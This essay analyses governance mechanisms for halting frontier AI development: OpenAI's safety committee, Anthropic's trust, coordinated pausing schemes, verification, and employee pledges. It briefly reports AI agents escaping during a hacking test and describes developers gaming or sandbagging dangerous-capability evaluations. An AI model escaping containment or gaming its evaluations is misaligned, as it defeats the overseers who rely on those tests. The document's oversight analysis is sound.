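Delaware and California both gave the foundation a year to have a second director who serves only on its board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment satisfies the Delaware terms given in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's memorandum specifies a "current" director, and he was not a director in October 2025, but this probably matters little.

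The committee's weakest point may be its membership. If directors with seats on both boards disliked a halt, they could presumably vote to replace Kolter as chair. The memorandum requires notice to California when the committee's authority changes, but not when its members change.

Still, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence that it has, but the public doesn't know which models they affected or how long they lasted.

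### OpenAI's promise to stop

The Preparedness Framework goes further than the committee's explicit powers, because it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally and includes the promise to halt development at the "critical" level. But the chief executive, who is under the most pressure to continue, holds this broader power. He or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group.

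In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI rules. Breaking it can bring penalties under SB 53. But according to Not For Private Gain, this policy applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases and leaves out the promise to stop developing a critical model. That promise, the one most relevant to a halt, is in the older framework, which is harder to enforce. California could argue that the older framework is also a published policy that OpenAI must follow, but OpenAI would presumably reply that it wrote the new one to comply with SB 53.

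As of September, OpenAI hadn't updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release or specify the safeguards that a model at the critical level would need. OpenAI had intended to specify those safeguards before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it, executives were deciding whether to continue at the same time as they were writing the conditions for doing so.

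### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust now elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three.

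*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before Anthropic's IPO filing that the trust could block important decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so the trustees can advise but can't order an engineer to stop a training run.

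Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board. First they would need four directors willing to order a halt, and might have to remove some directors to get them. Those four would then have to outvote the founders' three directors. Dario Amodei would have to obey, or the board would have to dismiss him. Finally, the staff would have to accept the decision. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of succeeding, the attempt would have a 41% chance. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a release with only its own vote and management's obedience.

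The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. In early October, it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. If the three trust directors had voted for a halt and the other three directors against, he could have decided the matter.

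The trustees' lack of shares is an advantage here, because they would not lose money if a halt lowered the share price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. A halt that lowered the price by a tenth would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

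But the trustees may know too little to act. The four in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a group suited to good governance rather than AI safety. They are well qualified to notice that an executive is being evasive, but would need expert advice to judge whether a model is dangerous. The pre-listing charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but starting a training run isn't known to be one of them.

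### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither investors nor founders can simply vote one out. But a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to a 2023 account by lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe". Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until October 2026, when it filed it with its other papers (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

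If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, the people most likely to resist a halt could lawfully defeat the trust behind it. Employees could vote instead of threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff had to in 2023. But the founders couldn't overrule the trust this way if the staff supported the halt. Employees' expectations about each other would matter again, this time in a formal vote.

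Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares for such votes. The shares have no financial value, and an employee who joins a rival loses them. A researcher who leaves for a competitor over safety therefore gives up a vote on the trust's future, and the people who remain may be more content with how things are, as in Hirschman's railway problem.

The founders' control has limits. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote their joint share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, who may be even less willing to support a halt. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would then have more power than anyone else at Anthropic, though that may be many years away.

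### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a binding pause, close to an automatic stop, until the company removed it in February 2026. Anthropic published the revision within days of the Pentagon's ultimatum over military uses, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to assess the risk and argue that its safeguards are good enough, as it tried to do in its 186-page report in August, but it doesn't have to pause. The policy gives outsiders no way to stop the work if they find that argument weak.

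It is also unclear who at Anthropic would make the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" to refer such a decision to the board. According to Mowshowitz, the filing indicates that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. Directors who ordered a halt while other labs continued would be going against what the company had just told its investors.

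Outsiders have even less control over Google DeepMind. It is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes. DeepMind's managers can delay a model, and Google's ethics reviewers can reject a project, but Alphabet's leadership can overrule both. Google can also rewrite its safety framework, just as it deleted its pledge on weapons. The independent ethics body that DeepMind's British staff have asked for would be a first step towards the kind of outside control that OpenAI and Anthropic already have.

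### Why small vetoes are easier to believe

A commitment is credible if its maker will still have a reason to keep it, or be forced to, when the time comes. The threat of a veto must be credible in the same way, because executives can ignore it if using the veto would do more damage than its holder could accept.

Suppose a committee's only power is to cancel a model. In this invented example, cancelling would cost 100, and the committee puts the expected harm from release at 30. A committee that weighs both figures won't cancel, and executives know this, so they have little reason to make the model safer. Now suppose the committee can order a four-week delay, which costs 5 and gives engineers time to reduce the expected harm by 20. The committee would gain by ordering the delay, so executives expect it to. If they could fix the problem beforehand for 3, they would do so without waiting for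 the order.

Routine delays also give everyone practice. Employees learn who gives the order and what happens next, and they see that the company survives. Each delay they accept gives them more reason to expect their colleagues to accept another. By contrast, OpenAI's directors fired the CEO in 2023, using their greatest power before staff had seen them use a smaller one.

The committee may have asked for delays only when management was already inclined to agree, in which case the lack of pushback shows very little. Two delays also don't show that anyone would obey an order to stop for a year. The public learned about the delays only because Kolter had to testify. If OpenAI announced each delay and the reasons for it, employees and investors could begin to treat such orders as normal.

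Money also affects whether a proposed halt is credible. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, according to Zinner, and owes $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September, nearly all for computing. The proceeds would cover bills at that rate for well over a year. Trustees could therefore press for a delay of several months without threatening the company's survival, especially if it kept selling its existing models. An indefinite halt is less credible because Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion over a longer period.

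### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

None of this explains why a chief executive with the staff's support would obey a committee. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked a similar question about rulers and constitutions. The ruler in his model needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both would withdraw it when the ruler oversteps, the ruler has reason to respect the limits. But the groups often disagree about what counts as overstepping, and the ruler can abuse one group and share the gains with the other. A constitution helps by giving both groups the same definition of overstepping, so that each can expect the other to react.

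Suppose a chief executive releases a model that the safety committee has refused to approve, and will withdraw it only if both the researchers and the product staff protest. Each group gains 3 if the model is withdrawn and loses 1 by protesting, so each comes out 2 ahead if both protest, while a group that protests alone loses 1. The researchers should protest if they think there is a more than one in three chance that the product staff will join them.

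If the rule is vague, they might see only a 30% chance that the product staff will also call the release a breach, so they stay quiet even if they are certain it is one. A clear rule might raise that chance to 90%, and both groups would protest. The chief executive could still divide them by paying the product staff a bonus worth 2.5 to stay quiet.

If OpenAI released a model in defiance of a formal order from the committee, almost everyone would recognise that it had broken its rules. People would find it much harder to agree that the company had told the committee too little about an incident, and few employees would know enough to judge. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" matters, so staff can't easily tell when the committee's approval is required.

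Anthropic made its policy less useful to insiders trying to halt the lab when it removed the binding commitment to pause. Previously, staff who thought the safeguards had fallen behind could accuse the company of breaking a specific promise. Now they would have to argue that its risk assessment was unconvincing, and reasonable colleagues may disagree about that.

California and Delaware could be part of the reaction that Weingast's argument requires. A state can go to court even if every employee sides with management, and its lawyers have no OpenAI shares to lose. But it can enforce a term only if someone can prove that OpenAI broke it, so it needs clear rules at least as much as the staff do.

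### When a veto goes wrong

A committee with a strong veto may stop safe models. If 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, it will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so eleven out of twelve flagged models are safe. Two weeks of further checks on all 108 flagged models could be justified to catch the 9 dangerous ones, but permanently banning the 99 safe ones would not be. If models are flagged only when a second, independent and equally accurate test agrees, about 45% of the flagged models are dangerous.

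Whoever holds the veto may also misuse it or come under someone else's influence. A director with ties to a competitor could delay a product for the competitor's benefit, and one who depends on the company for business could approve everything. Trustees who choose their own successors could drift from the views of everyone they are supposed to protect. Frazier calls Anthropic's reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

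Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as a contrast. Twitter's directors had to accept a very high offer even if they distrusted the buyer, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's directors could defend a costly halt on the same grounds, though the duty is loose enough that they could probably defend carrying on too.

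OpenAI's directors have stronger grounds for a halt. The company's charter requires them to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to argue that a safety delay was improper because it cost them money. Directors who opposed the delay could still argue that it harmed the mission, for example by letting a less careful lab get ahead.

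Error, misuse and capture need different protections. A mistaken stop does less harm if it expires after a few weeks unless the committee renews it and gives written reasons. The holder is less tempted to misuse the power if it only allows them to stop work, not to sell the company or choose who runs it. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help against capture, and OpenAI has promised California such rules, along with annual training for directors who sit on both boards. A longer stop could require the agreement of a second body, such as the full foundation board.

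Safeguards against misuse of a veto can also weaken its legitimate use. Anthropic's failsafe lets shareholders act against trustees who abuse their position, but shareholders could just as easily use it against trustees who become unpopular for correctly warning of a danger. One remedy would be to bar anyone from removing the veto's holder or changing its powers while a stop is in force. If the stop also expired after a few weeks, the holder would have time to make its case but could not halt the company indefinitely. California's memorandum contains neither rule, so OpenAI's foundation could lawfully replace the committee's chair the day after he ordered a halt.

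## Agreeing to stop together

Even if insiders had a perfect veto at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could carry on and perhaps take the lead. An engineer who refuses to work on a model has a similar worry, that colleagues will do the work instead. One remedy is a promise that takes effect only if others do their part. Companies could promise to pause whenever any of them finds a dangerous model. Employees could make a conditional pledge, which binds them to act only if a stated number of others make it too. How much such promises achieve depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would keep its promise.

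### Would a lab stop if its rival did?

Suppose labs A and B are equally advanced and each wants more time to make its models safe. The first table shows a coordination game.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by continuing if B continues (0 rather than −2). A should pause if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause, so A needs only enough assurance about what B will do.

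In the second table, a lab that continues alone gains 5 instead of 2, perhaps because it would win most of the market.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 2 by continuing, so assurance that B will pause isn't enough to make A pause. The labs also need a penalty for breaking the agreement. If a lab that breaks it has a 60% chance of being caught and loses 5 when caught, continuing alone is worth 2 on average, as in the first table. Inspections and penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but the labs still have to trust each other enough to start.

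Neither assurance nor penalties will help if the labs would rather race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always cut corners can expect 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster in which they lose everything. Both therefore do better by racing if the risk of disaster is below about 13%. Executives who privately put the risk at 5% would have no reason to want an agreement.

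Axios called the labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but some of what their leaders say fits the first table better. At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* went further, saying the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

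The same essay warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. Both statements can be true. A lab that openly kept training after the others stopped would anger governments, customers and its own staff, so it might prefer to stop too. If it could keep training in secret, it would avoid that anger. Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend mainly on how easily they could cheat without anyone noticing.

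Statements like these are also weak evidence that a lab would stop. An executive who planned to cheat would have reason to say "I'll stop if you do", since it might persuade a rival to stop. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). How a lab responds to proposals for inspection is better evidence of its intentions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits (Axios). OpenAI may have had sound objections to those particular bills, but a lab that wants assurance about its rivals should generally want somebody to audit them.

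Some researchers don't think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, the 5 in the second table is too high, and a lab might do better by pausing even without a penalty for cheating.

### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

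In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme for the leading AI developers. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Instead of stopping everyone for a fixed period, the scheme would stop certain work each time a model failed a test. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
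2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
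5. Developers resume work once their models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett call the threshold for danger one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme, but they don't set it or define a "similar" model. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes a lab pause.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
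|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least because nobody can enforce it. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best mix of useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually make pausing compulsory. Under a contract, a developer could keep training and pay the penalty, because courts often won't force a company to do what it promised. In the second table, if a penalty of 1 were certain to be imposed, a lab that continued alone would still get 4, more than the 3 it would get by pausing.

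In the summer of 2026, the labs were still far from step 3. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training at about the same time, but Anthropic disclosed its pause only later. A mutual auditor could have told each company that the other had stopped, and either might then have paused for longer. The break-in at Hugging Face also supports the 2023 paper's warning that testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they got out.

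### Competition law

Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. The EU bans agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett add that American courts may refuse to accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence.

They suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk, though they are not competition lawyers and recommend that developers get a formal legal opinion. Each developer could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. An auditor could tell developers about a failed test, so that they never talk to each other. The developers could also consult the competition authorities first, or ask for an exemption like those some other industries have received.

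The legally safest option is for Anthropic and OpenAI to each announce a policy without discussing it. This is also the least reassuring option, because neither company knows how the other will interpret "dangerous" or when the other will start training again. An auditor under contract with both companies can settle those questions in advance. A law requiring both companies to pause would avoid the legal risk of an agreement, because they would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

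### Tests that developers can game

Under the scheme, failing a test has serious consequences for the developer, so developers have a reason to train models that pass the tests but are still dangerous. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett propose keeping some of the test questions and methods secret. A developer could also submit one model and release another. OpenAI's documentation shows that the version of GPT-4 examined by outside testers differed from the one the company released. An auditor can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model, which changes if anyone alters the model.

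Companies might also trigger a pause for commercial reasons, deliberately failing a test to hold back competitors or to catch up with them. Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, which Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed, raised similar suspicions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Having an outside auditor run the tests would make such manipulation harder, though a leader would still benefit from a pause triggered by a real failure.

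A pause may also achieve less than it seems to. Researchers could keep improving their methods on small models and then make a sudden leap when large training runs resume. Some safety work makes models more capable too. The scheme therefore has to limit both training and research, and research is much harder to inspect.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The catch-up would take longer than six months because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

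If both countries stopped training but kept installing chips, a country that cheated could catch up faster because it would have more computing power. By month 24 of the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. The leader would have to spend more on monitoring as the pause went on, and in Gan's main example, monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth after about 19 months.

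Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both sides do verified safety research during the pause, it can last about 25 months. These figures come from assumed inputs, so they are better evidence of what makes a pause last than of how long one would last. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause.

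Two American labs are more alike than Gan's two countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But labs in the same country answer to the same courts, and one regulator could put inspectors in both, so monitoring should be easier.

Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), compares three racing labs with three labs under a common rule. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while the labs under the common rule take 69 months. Each racing lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it adds. If one lab slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its competitors slow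 down too, but only part of the way. The White House accord wouldn't slow the race in this model, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much computing power it uses to make its models more capable. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, so the accord does at least include the main American competitors.

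In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and Chinese companies to have less reason to build the most advanced models. By 2026 Chinese models were closing the gap, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That is an argument against America stopping alone, but it would count against a joint pause only if nobody could check whether China was keeping to it.

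### Employees as inspectors

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on certain AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. Scher suggests anonymous channels and large rewards, modelled on an American financial whistleblower programme that pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Known AI companies could have resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that their company isn't doing banned research.

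The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to get out. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, a project known to five people has a 23% chance of exposure and one known to fifty has a 92% chance. For the same reason, it was risky for OpenAI's directors to brief many people before they dismissed Altman. A large training run needs dozens of people, so a lab would struggle to hide one from its own staff.

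A small research project is easier to hide than a large one. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, to work out about half of the new methods in two well-known models. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. AI agents are also doing more of the research, and a lab that relied on them would have fewer employees who could report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification would become much harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites. It recommends starting work on verification tools early because some will take years to build.

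Governments don't need all of these tools to begin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they start with openness and confidence-building and work up in stages to its full draft treaty, as countries have often done in arms control. Amodei's proposals, as Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include evaluators inside every lab with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could check a short pause at a few American companies well before anyone could verify a worldwide one.

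### Staff who might leave during a pause

A lab that pauses may lose the people who build its models. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, argues that a sudden pause could cause a revolt as large as the one over Altman's dismissal. Researchers who make models more capable often have high status and long-standing friendships in the company, so they can mobilise others. If they moved to a lab that was still training, they would take their knowledge with them. Executives who expect a revolt or departures have a strong reason never to pause.

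Paying researchers in shares makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in shares, and a long pause would halve the value of the shares. Staying would then be worth $700,000, while a rival might offer the full $1 million. If the lab had paid her $900,000 in cash and $100,000 in shares, staying would be worth $950,000, and she might not leave for an extra $50,000.

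One reader of the post therefore recommended paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggested that labs buy back the shares employees already own. The post proposes giving staff early warning, planning other work for them and offering paid leave, for several years if necessary. A commenter suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if their normal work stopped. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it moved people to security and safety work, but its pause was too short to show whether they would have stayed for a year.

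Protecting pay is expensive, and another reader thought it would be self-defeating because a lab would be spending its savings on people who weren't advancing its models while competitors trained thousands of new researchers to replace them. That objection is strong against a lab that pauses alone. If all the leading labs paused together, a dissatisfied researcher would have fewer places to go, and no competitor could make an offer like Microsoft's in 2023. She could still found a start-up, so an agreement would have to cover new companies too.

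Money also can't compensate people who mainly want to work on the most advanced models. But protecting pay helps even before a pause begins, because staff who wouldn't lose a fortune can judge more honestly whether their lab should stop.

### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

Employees who want a halt could borrow the crowdfunding rule that nobody pays unless pledges reach a target. Suppose a lab has 100 key researchers, and each can sign a promise to refuse to work on a particular model if at least 60 of them sign. A trusted third party, perhaps a law firm, checks each signer's identity and keeps the names secret. When the sixtieth person signs, the third party tells all 60 who the others are, and they refuse together. If fewer than 60 have signed by a set date, it destroys the list.

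To see how this changes the risk, consider the junior colleague who would gain 1 from a successful halt (*b*) and lose 4 from a failed one (*k*). Suppose 60 refusers would have a 90% chance of stopping the model and a smaller group would have no chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that enough colleagues will join.

If she refuses openly, her chance of success is 27% (30% of 90%), and refusing is worth 0.27 × 1 − 0.73 × 4, or about −2.7. If she signs the pledge instead, she loses nothing in the 70% of cases where too few people sign. In the other 30%, she acts with a 90% chance of success, which is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. Signing is worth 0.15 on average, so she should sign, and that would be true even if she put the chance of reaching 60 at only 1%. She now has to judge only whether 60 people would be enough, not whether that many will join.

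The pledge also removes the need for someone to go first. If all 100 researchers have participation thresholds between 10 and 50, nobody will sign a public letter, because it starts with no names. All of them could sign the pledge, because nobody has to act unless at least 59 others do too. The pledge also reduces free riding, because a person who wants a halt but doesn't sign might leave it one signature short of the 60 it needs.

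Organisers would have to choose the trigger carefully. If they set it at 40, and 40 refusers had only a 60% chance of success, the junior colleague would expect to lose 1 whenever the pledge took effect, so she wouldn't sign. If they set it at 95, she would feel safe, but the pledge would probably never take effect.

It is unclear whether any lab's staff have tried this. The best-known campaigns at Google and OpenAI took other forms. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned, but the threat didn't depend on how many people signed. The July 2026 letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), but it didn't commit them to do anything. A pledge that failed might never become public, because the third party would have destroyed the names.

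### What a pledge leaves unsolved

If only 45 of the 100 researchers want a halt, the pledge fails, as it should. Provided that people trusted the process enough to sign, the organisers would learn that they needed to persuade more researchers. They should decide beforehand whether the third party may publish the total, because a lab's leaders could use a count of 45 to show that most key staff were content, while the organisers could use it to show how many were willing to refuse.

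The risk of a leak deters cautious people most. If the junior colleague would lose 4 whenever a failed pledge leaked, a leak risk of just over 5% would stop her from signing. Ada, who would gain 3 from a halt and lose only 1 from a failure, would sign even if she were certain that a failed pledge would leak. An unreliable third party could therefore end up with a short list of the boldest researchers, which is the list a hostile manager would want. Approaching an outsider is itself risky, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests. A lawyer with a duty of confidentiality is a safer choice than a friend at a nonprofit, and the pledge shouldn't contain company secrets.

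Once the pledge takes effect, management knows whom it has to win back, and could offer the most senior signatories the kind of retention bonus that Alex Turner feared at Google. Signatories could each leave a deposit with the third party, for example $100,000, which they would lose if they went back to work. That would discourage them from returning, but it wouldn't offset a $15 million bonus. Some people might also sign without intending to keep the pledge, to find out who the others were.

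The lab may be able to finish the model without the people who sign. If it needs 50 researchers and 40 haven't signed, it has to find only ten more, or have AI agents do the work of ten. If the junior colleague expects this, she may put the chance of success below 80%, and then she won't sign. A pledge is therefore most useful to people the lab can't replace before the planned release.

American labour law gives little protection to employees who jointly refuse work over public safety. It also generally excludes supervisors, and many key researchers lead teams. Signatories would have stronger legal protection if they pledged to refuse only illegal orders, but the pledge would then cover far fewer of the situations that worry them.

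Even 60 refusals at one lab wouldn't stop its competitors. Employees could write a pledge that took effect only if 60 key researchers signed at each of three labs, so that signers wouldn't give a rival the lead. But if each lab independently had a 50% chance of reaching 60, all three would reach it only one time in eight. News of strong support at one lab could raise the chances at the others, so the third party might do better to announce when each lab reached 60, without naming the signers.
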